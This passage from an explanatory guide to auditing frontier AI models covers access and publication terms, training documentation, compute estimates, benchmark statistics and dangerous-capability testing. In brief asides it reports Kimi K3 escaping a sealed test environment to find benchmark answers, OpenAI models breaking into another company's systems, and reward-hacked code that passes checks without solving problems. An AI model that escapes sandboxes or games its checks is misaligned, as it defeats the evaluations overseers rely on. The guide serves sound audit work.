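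The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes a more restrictive view in its report on third-party assessments. It wants assessors to prove they can protect confidential material before they receive any, and then to receive "only the minimum information necessary." In its view, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go, and outside assessment supplements internal testing rather than replacing it. But the Forum accepts that independent testing usually requires more hands-on access than checking the developer's own work.

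"Enough for the test" and "the minimum necessary" could describe the same access until auditors find something unexpected. If Tern behaves strangely in the second week, its auditors may need logs that nobody thought necessary when signing the contract. Under the Forum's approach, the developer would decide whether to hand them over.

### Who may publish, and who may withdraw

Publication terms determine whether anyone else learns what the auditors found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier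 arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But each company kept the right to withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know which four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Companies could also redact or anonymize their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

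METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgment about what was relevant. It wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

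Auditors can ask for stricter terms. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They also propose that auditors draw a negative inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. For Tern, a clause along these lines would close most of the gaps in METR's pilot:

> The auditors will publish their report on the day of release. The developer will see a draft one week earlier and may correct errors of fact. It may also remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it may not remove a finding for being unfavorable. The auditors will mark each removal in the report and state whether it affects a conclusion. If either side ends the audit early, the auditors may say so publicly.

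### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about outside testing. With enough token probabilities, an outsider can work out details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might in extreme cases let someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A leaked list of weaknesses in the safety filters would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Testing takes staff time and can delay a release.

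Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can "likely" reduce most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines, or they can visit the developer's offices. Developers can issue accounts that expire, record every action, limit each evaluator's access to what the task requires, and require nondisclosure agreements. To save staff time, they can use standard contracts and appoint one person to handle requests. This reply is good on leaks but weaker on staff time, since somebody still has to set up the protections and supervise the visitors.

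Technical protections are less ready. A secure enclave is sealed-off hardware that runs the test without letting either side see the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Evaluators also have information to keep confidential. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the debate has concentrated on developers' security and overlooked the evaluators'. If Tern's developer can read the auditors' prompts, it could train the next version to pass the same tests. The contract should therefore specify who can read the prompts and whether the developer may train on them.

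A more ambitious proposal is the embedded assessment, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines as one where independent evaluators get access like an employee's to systems, staff and documents, usually on site. This makes it easier to protect sensitive material and to follow up on surprises, although evaluators may see secrets unrelated to their task. There have been two small trials. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, but they couldn't query the model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments, and the AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed the idea with minimum conditions. Charnock,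 Williams and colleagues want evaluators to be there continuously, publish at least every quarter, and receive any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

### When a government objects

A government may intervene even if a developer and an auditor agree. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

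Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of US organizations could use it for now. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test the new models, the second such setback in a month. The White House had asked only to test first, but when outside testers have a week or less before launch, testing second can mean testing a model already on sale. Washington had not yet published its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell how long the American review might take.

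The administration dropped the request in October, so developers were again free to give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times. The reversal does not require them to do so, and the institute still has to negotiate access to each new model.

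## Checking the record of how the model was trained

Tern's auditors should spend the first of their ten reserved days reading the developer's account of how it trained the model. The account can help them find problems that tests would catch late or miss, and they can check some of its claims themselves.

### What each part of the record can reveal

The list of data sources shows what the model could have learned. If Tern's data contain almost no Estonian, the auditors can warn customers about this gap even if they have no time to test smaller languages. If the data include users' conversations, the auditors have a reason to look for memorized personal information. The developer may also have trained Tern on text that another model wrote, and Tern could have picked up that model's errors. With access to the data itself, auditors can look for leaked test questions, which would inflate Tern's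 scores.

The cut-off date is the date of the newest training data. Auditors can check it by turning off web search and asking about events on either side of it. If the record gives a September cut-off but Tern can name the winner of an election held that November, the developer must have added later data that the record omits. A failure to answer proves less, because the training data may contain little about the last few months before the cut-off, which few people had written about by then.

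Filtering records describe what the developer removed from the training data. A statement such as "We removed harmful content" is of little use to an auditor, who needs to know what the developer counted as harmful, how it found that content, how much it removed and at which stage of training. The amount of computing power used in training gives a rough idea of how capable the model might be, and in the EU it also affects which legal duties apply.

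The post-training goals show auditors what the developer rewarded. If Tern was rewarded for code that passed automatic checks, it may have learned to pass the checks without solving the problem, so somebody should read the code. If it was rewarded for answers users liked, the auditors should look for flattery. Some developers also publish a description of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Without one, auditors can't easily tell a failure of training from a deliberate policy. A refusal to discuss an election could be either.

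Known failures of earlier versions are some of the best leads for auditors. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a sealed-off test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Auditors of its successor would want to know what Moonshot changed and check the test logs for the same behavior. Earlier checkpoints also help auditors find the cause of a problem. If Tern helps with cyberattacks and last month's checkpoint did not, the auditors should ask what the developer trained the model on in between.

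### From model cards to the EU's documentation form

Model documentation began with much smaller systems. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. Their examples were programs that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. A year earlier, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets, which record who collected a dataset, how and why. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues listed model cards, datasheets and system cards among the ways to govern language models, but noted that research had not yet shown whether such measures worked.

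System cards for the leading models can now exceed a hundred pages. Most of those pages describe tests and safeguards, while the training data often get only a few paragraphs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the training as well. Signatories of the Code of Practice can do so on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has the following entries:

| Subject | What the developer records | Intended readers |
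|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Authenticity | Evidence of where the model comes from | AI Office, national authorities |
| Properties | Architecture, types of input and output, number of parameters | All three, but only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters |
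| Distribution | How customers can get the model, and its license | All three, in differing detail |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of product | All three |
| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software needed | Downstream providers |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, what the developer optimized for, reasons for key choices | AI Office, national authorities |
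| Data in outline | Types of data, broad categories of source, cleaning and other processing | All three |
| Data in detail | How the developer obtained and selected the data, quantity, subjects and languages, measures against unsuitable sources and bias | AI Office, national authorities |
| Computing and energy | Training time, number of operations, energy used, computation needed to run the model, methods of measurement | AI Office, national authorities |

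The authorities see the entries meant for them only if they ask. Outside auditors are not among the intended readers, so Tern's auditors need a clause in their contract to get the form. They may also find it unfinished, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to have it ready only when they put the model on the market. Signatories must update the documentation and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release, so a later auditor can at least see what changed.

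The entries are short. The recommended length is 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind it. There is no entry for the cut-off date, known failures, test results or earlier checkpoints, so auditors have to request those separately. (The Code's chapter on safety and security covers further documentation for the most advanced models.)

Developers can also meet their legal duty without the form. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta or Moonshot. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that its documentation complies.

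### What developers publish and withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model and its use. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

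Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

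Commercial secrecy can't fully explain the gaps in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. These four have competitors too, but perhaps their customers insist on knowing more.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which introduced new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies did become more secretive, such as AI21 Labs, which published its training computation in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. The scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that left the work to the researchers. An auditor can use the index to see what to ask for, but a high score doesn't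 mean the disclosures are true.

### Checking a figure for computing power

Auditors can calculate the amount of computation used in training to check the record. For each training token, the computer multiplies each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The total number of operations is about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

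Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's technical paper gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is limited confirmation, because Meta supplied both inputs and may well have used the same formula. The check would catch a slip or an inconsistent statement, but not a false token count.

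Hardware records provide a second estimate of the training compute. Meta's model card lists about 30.8 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for this model, and its paper reports around 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip. At 3,600 seconds per hour, the total is 30.8 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion, or about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 17% above the first estimate, which is reasonable agreement for such rough methods. These numbers also come from Meta, but in a live audit, the auditors could compare the chip-hours with scheduling logs or cloud bills. A developer would find it hard to falsify all of these records consistently.

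The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks. Developers may use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. This margin doesn't matter for Llama 3.1, because even 30% less than its estimate would be 2.7 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. If Tern's developer reported 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, and the auditors would need to examine the method closely.

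Auditors would also have to check what the developer counted as training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the total should include fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so a figure for pre-training alone may be too low.

The formula can also overstate training compute if a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model divided largely into 896 parts called experts, of which 16 are active at once. About 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters work on any one token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If an auditor used the full count in the formula, K3 would seem to pass the EU threshold after 0.6 trillion training tokens, rather than the 16 trillion it would take with the correct count.

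### Checking the effect of filtering

Auditors can sometimes test what a training choice did to the model. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as post-training increased. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely.

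Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its new Kimi model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want them to extend the frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The released model solved 81% of the tasks. A checkpoint trained with the security material included solved 90.5%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%.

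The unfiltered checkpoint makes this unusually good evidence. With only the scores for K3 and K3.1 Pro, an auditor would see hacking ability more than double and couldn't tell whether the filtering had done anything. The score rose 57.2 points over K3 without filtering and 47.7 with it, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. The rest presumably came from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

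Even a sixth may be too high, because the test may have been very small. Moonshot published four scores, including 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, and they exactly match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes out of 21. A larger test could produce the same percentages. But if there were 21 tasks, the model succeeded on only two fewer with filtering, which could easily be chance. An auditor should ask Moonshot for the number of tasks and the results of repeated runs.

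Filtering may have had only a modest effect here because K3.1 Pro inherited K3's earlier training and so probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer that filtered its data from the start of pre-training might see a larger drop. The test also covers only one skill, exploiting a known flaw with a hint, and the effect on finding new flaws could be different. It is also unclear how long the reduction would last in practice, since anyone with the published weights could train the model on security material again.

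### What the record cannot prove

An auditor can't tell whether a developer's documents are complete by reading them, because the developer could describe every listed dataset accurately and leave another off the list. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

The documents also don't prove that they describe the model the auditors are testing. If a developer distributes the weights, it can put a secure hash on the EU form. This is a short code that anyone can compute from the files, and it changes if the files change. For a model that customers reach online, the form accepts a web address instead, but the developer can replace the model behind that address at any time.

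Auditors should lower their confidence only in the conclusions that a gap in the record affects. If Tern's developer can't say whether test questions were in the training data, high scores on public benchmarks are weak evidence of ability. If the developer says it filtered out material on weapons but has no record of the method or the amount, the auditors should give the filtering no weight in their conclusion about weapons. If the chip-hours imply twice the reported computation, they should ask about an undisclosed stage of training, and doubt the rest of the record too until they get an answer. A missing figure for energy use would not affect their conclusions on any of the topics they chose for Tern.

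## Measuring what the model can and cannot do

After reading the training record, Tern's auditors can start testing. They have six days for factual accuracy, and they should come away with more than one percentage. A company that wants to build on Tern needs to know which subjects it gets wrong, whether it sounds certain when it is wrong, and whether it will answer the same question correctly next time. Auditors can build such a profile by running many tests and keeping the results separate. (Dangerous abilities require tests of their own.)

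### HELM's grid of tasks and metrics

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University that became a template for this work. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its core tasks. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. The Stanford team raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organizations on the same tasks. They used the same style of prompt throughout, since a score depends partly on the prompt. The tests cost about $38,000 in fees to developers and used 19,500 hours of computing on graphics chips.

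In HELM, a scenario combines a task, such as answering questions, with a type of text and a language. The core set had 16 scenarios, all in English. The team wanted to apply seven metrics to each scenario and managed to cover 98 of the 112 combinations.

| Metric | What it measures | A result from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is right | OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all nine question-answering scenarios |
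| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | On HellaSwag, a test of completing short passages, the two most accurate models were off by 29 and 34 points |
| Robustness | Accuracy after changes such as typing errors | TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect | A Cohere model fell from 81% to 66% on HellaSwag |
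| Bias | Stereotypes, and how evenly the model mentions different groups | On questions about stories, all but three models had the same score for racial representation |
| Toxicity | How often an automatic tool rates the output as offensive | Several models reached 2% to 3% on questions about stories, while all stayed below 1% on questions from web searches |
| Efficiency | Time and computation needed | text-davinci-002 took 0.21 seconds to judge one search result, probably too slow for a search engine that judges them one by one |

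The grid shows weaknesses that a list of accuracy scores would hide. TNLG v2 had the third-best accuracy on the questions about stories, but a few typing errors could halve it. Liang and colleagues also listed many possible scenarios and metrics before choosing any, so they could publish what their tests left out, such as questions in neglected English dialects.

Later versions dropped much of the grid. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) kept only tests of ability and added medicine, law and translation. It dropped the typing errors and changes of dialect because results on these had closely correlated with plain accuracy, and it dropped calibration because customers could no longer get probabilities from many newer models. These are fair reasons for a public ranking, but they carry less weight in an audit. The audited model may be an exception to a correlation found across 30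 models, and auditors with grey-box access can get the probabilities that the public can't.

Other teams extended HELM to images, audio and medical work. Volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and will add no new results to HELM's rankings, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Tern's auditors could still run HELM's tests, but they would have to test any very recent rival model themselves.

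Auditors should also read some of the raw prompts and answers. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports in a June 2026 correction that a bug had left out the background text for some questions, so the models had been answering questions about passages they couldn't see. Fixing the bug changed the scores only slightly, but readers of the original ranking couldn't have detected the problem from the percentages alone.

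### Win rates and weights

HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, which is the fraction of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. This avoids combining percentages with scores on other scales.

In a ranking, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. In HELM's 2022 results, text-davinci-002 ranked first on both TruthfulQA, where it beat the runner-up by 62.0% to 35.4%, and a test of general knowledge, where it won by 38.9% to 38.5%.

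A model's win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose Tern beats its only rival, Gull, on two tests out of three, so their win rates are 67% and 33%. Then two more models join the comparison. Both do worse than Tern and Gull on the first two tests, but on the third they rank below Gull and above Tern. Tern still beats every model on two tests and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 67%. Gull now beats two of its three competitors on each of the first two tests and all three on the third, so its win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3, or 78%. Gull has overtaken Tern although neither model's answers have changed. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies the method as a Borda count, a way of counting votes that has the same problem in elections.

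Averaging the scores avoids this, but the choice of weights can then reverse the ranking. Suppose Tern gets 88% on coding tasks and 70% on medical questions, while Gull gets 80% and 82%:

| Weight on coding | Weight on medicine | Tern | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 30% | 70% | 75.4 | 81.4 |

Tern leads if coding gets more than 60% of the weight, and otherwise Gull ties or leads. Auditors can report this threshold so that a software company and a clinic can each see how the models compare under their own weights. Equal weighting is also a choice, and here it favors Gull.

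Real rankings hide similar reversals. GPT-4 came first overall in HELM Lite in 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo did better on medical exam questions, and Yi, a much smaller model, was best on questions about stories.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Someone who wants to use Tern for a task outside HELM's grid can't use a benchmark score of 80% to predict how well it will do unless they know what made the benchmark's questions hard.

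Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to solve this by rating the questions before rating the models. Their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales for the kinds of thinking and knowledge a question requires. Each scale runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for anything beyond the hardest level described. A question about a drug dose might get a 4 for medical knowledge and a 2 for arithmetic. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version had 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

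Once the questions have ratings, auditors can plot a model's success against each kind of demand. They might find that Tern answers nearly all questions at level 2 of medical knowledge, half of those at level 4 and almost none above that. Its scores on all 18 scales form an ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also train a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings of past questions and whether the model got them right. The assessor then uses a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success.

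They report that the assessor predicted performance well, both on new questions of familiar kinds and on tasks and benchmarks it had never seen. It did better than predictors that worked directly from the question text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This is promising for model-level audits because the eventual task is always unfamiliar. An auditor could publish Tern's profile, and a company could rate a few hundred of its own tasks and get a forecast of Tern's performance on them before buying anything.

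Auditors can also use the ratings to see what existing benchmarks actually measure. If a test of reasoning requires a lot of specialist knowledge, auditors can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks reasoning ability or knowledge.

The method still depends on the 18 scales covering whatever makes a task hard for the model. The first version contains only text, so a company can't use it to predict whether Tern will misread a photograph of a meter. And if the assessor learns from questions that leaked into a model's training data, it will overestimate that model.

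### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. An assessor would expect a strong model to do very well on these. The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers in a row, four for each prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

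The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most families, at 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model passed 18.6%. When one success in four tries was enough, the top five reached 100%, so they could do the tasks, but not every time. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

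Some drop is unavoidable when a model has to succeed repeatedly. If a model is right 97% of the time and each try is independent, it has about an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right (0.97⁵) and about a 61% chance of getting 16 in a row right (0.97¹⁶). The leading models passed 86% of families, far more than 61%, so their errors can't have been independent.

A model's errors cluster because some questions are much harder for it than others. If it can't make out a small detail in a picture, it will probably get that question and its variants wrong on most tries, while it never fails most other questions. Suppose a model gives 16 answers in each of 100 families, where a family is a question and its variants, and one wrong answer fails the family. If 3% of the 1,600 answers, or 48, are wrong, the model would fail 48 families if each error fell in a different one, but only 14 if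 each failed family had three or four errors.

Clustering affects what a customer can do about the errors. If Tern's mistakes were scattered at random, a customer could reduce them by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. This won't help with questions that Tern nearly always gets wrong, but auditors can find such questions, describe them and warn people about them.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore consists of known weak spots, and the 86% figure is not an error rate for everyday use. The figure also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models, and mentions no test of whether they would get 16 in a row.

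### How precise a score is

Suppose Tern answers 400 of 500 factual questions correctly. It scored 80%, but with a different 500 questions from the same subjects it would have scored slightly more or less. The usual estimate of this variation, the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

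For a 95% margin of error, auditors multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives about 3.5 points. They can report that Tern's score on questions of this kind is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. To halve the margin, they would need four times as many questions.

Repeating questions narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. If the auditors ask 125 questions four times each, they collect 500 answers, but because errors cluster by question, the margin stays close to the 7 points they would get from 125 answers. Errors also cluster within families of similar questions, so the margins for Humanity's First Exam treat each family as one unit, as Rojas (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

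When two models answer the same questions, auditors can compare them using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose Gull gets 415 of the 500 questions right, which puts it 3 points ahead of Tern, and that Gull alone was right on 25 questions and Tern alone on 10. The margin of error on the 3-point difference is then about 2.3 points, so the lead is probably real, even though it is smaller than the margin on either model's score. If the models had answered two different sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference would be 4.8 points and the lead could easily be luck.

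Some public rankings account for the margin of error. In April 2025, Scale AI's *Frontier Leaderboards* (2025) printed a margin beside every score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and gave the same rank to four models with scores from 7.2% to 9.2%. But this margin covers only chance differences in which questions the testers picked, not wrong answer keys, bugs or leaked questions, which can distort scores more.

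### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. On SvelteBench, a test of writing code with the web-building tool Svelte, 39 models tie at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Humanity's First Exam, is 41st with 98.9%, so its rank is of almost no use to a buyer.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models exceed 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Its response was Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Easy questions don't last forever either. The makers of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, have crossed out their statement that ordinary people beat every model. (Their human score, 83.7%, came from only nine people.)

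Harder questions make the differences between models visible again, but an auditor may not need such questions. A company that wants Tern to sort customers' letters gains nothing from learning how Tern does on expert-level questions. A saturated test can still serve as a minimum requirement, and a sudden fall to 90% on a new checkpoint would be an important warning. Auditors can also make an old test more demanding by requiring several correct answers in a row, as Humanity's First Exam does.

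### Leaked questions

Public benchmark questions tend to end up in training data because developers collect text from the internet. The model can then repeat an answer without being able to solve the problem. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained small, old-fashioned models on the test questions from HELM Lite's ten scenarios. These models reached the top of the ranking but were of little use for other tasks.

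A plain text search of the training data for test questions will miss translations and paraphrases. Auditors who don't have the data can compare a model's scores on old and new questions. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes an early example. Researchers gave two OpenAI models a school mathematics exam, then repeated the test with an exam that went online in May 2024. The models could not have seen the second exam because both had a cut-off date of October 2023.

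If Tern scored 92% on 500 public questions and 81% on 500 new ones, the 11-point gap would be well outside the margin of error of about 4 points. The gap would suggest leakage only if the new questions were no harder. The auditors could check this with an older model whose training ended before anyone published either set. If the older model does equally well on both, a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain Tern's gap.

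To check whether a model has memorized public test questions, auditors can reword the questions or change the numbers in them. A model that understands the method should do about as well on the altered questions, while one that has memorized the answers will do worse. Auditors can also give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it doesn't, the questions may still have leaked, since a model can benefit from leaked questions without being able to recite them.

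Keeping test questions secret can, for a time, prevent developers from training models on them. Google, for example, has published only 112 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam. But auditors who test a model on the developer's machines will need new questions each time, unless their contract bars the developer from training on the old ones.

### The case for and against one number

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index lets researchers compare models from different years, even when the older tests are saturated. For example, it shows that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months. This pattern would be hard to see in a table of 50 benchmarks. A single score loses less information than one might expect, because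 models that do well on one test usually do well on others.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found that results on many tests reflect several broad abilities, and that a change to a model could improve one while impairing another. If Tern's next checkpoint improved in reasoning but got worse at reading comprehension, its overall score might not change. An overall score is therefore useful for judging general progress, such as whether a new model is far enough ahead of its predecessors to deserve a longer audit, but a clinic can't use it to decide whether to trust the model with prescriptions.

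A prominent ranking also gives developers a reason to select their best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that an undisclosed policy let a few favored developers test many versions privately and release only the best-performing one. If ten versions of Tern all had a true accuracy of 80% and each was tested on a different set of 500 questions, the highest score would on average be nearly 3 points too high by luck alone. Tern's auditors should ask how many versions the developer tested before choosing the score in its system card, and repeat the test on new questions.

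## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Auditors who test Tern for dangerous capabilities want to know the most it can do, while a clinic that builds on it needs to know how well it usually does. The maximum matters because a criminal can try many times and needs only one success. If Tern completed an attack in one attempt out of 20, it would be unreliable, but someone who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

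Attackers also have more time than auditors, and can spend months after release improving their prompts and adding tools that did not exist during the audit. Auditors therefore try to give the model every advantage a capable attacker would have, and usually test it with its safeguards switched off. If the model succeeds, they have shown that it can do at least this much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound.

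### From a threat model to a threshold

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm and then design proxy tasks to estimate how capable it is of doing so. A proxy task is a safe stand-in for the harmful activity. Suppose Tern's auditors consider again the criminal group that wants to shut down a town's water supply, and conclude that such groups usually fail to get from the utility's office computers to the ones that run the pumps. They can't test the model on a real utility, so they build a simulated network with the same obstacle. The simulation may be easier to attack than a real utility, or it may have a quirk that stops the model but wouldn't stop a real attacker.

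The auditors then need a human baseline, which is how well or how quickly people do the same task. If a beginner with a search engine can finish the task in an afternoon, Tern's success adds little to the danger. Evaluators often estimate the baseline because timing experts is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network.

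The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model to show its full ability. Auditors try different prompts, give the model suitable software, and let it work for long enough. The computing budget can greatly affect the results. AISI allowed each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to be advancing. If Tern's auditors stop because they run out of money while the model's results are still improving, they should say so in the report.

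A model may approach the same task differently each time, so auditors repeat each test. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones.

Finally, the auditors compare the results with a threshold, which developers usually define in words. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal." Somebody has to decide which test results would meet that description, and should do so before seeing any scores. They also have to decide what happens if the evidence is unclear. Based on early results, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold, a conclusion that is much easier to support than a finding that the model had reached it.

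### Biology and chemistry

Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons have to be less direct, since evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Evaluators can instead ask the model questions that require specialist knowledge, or have it find mistakes in a written laboratory procedure. A good score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but a beginner using it might still lack the manual skill to do the lab work.

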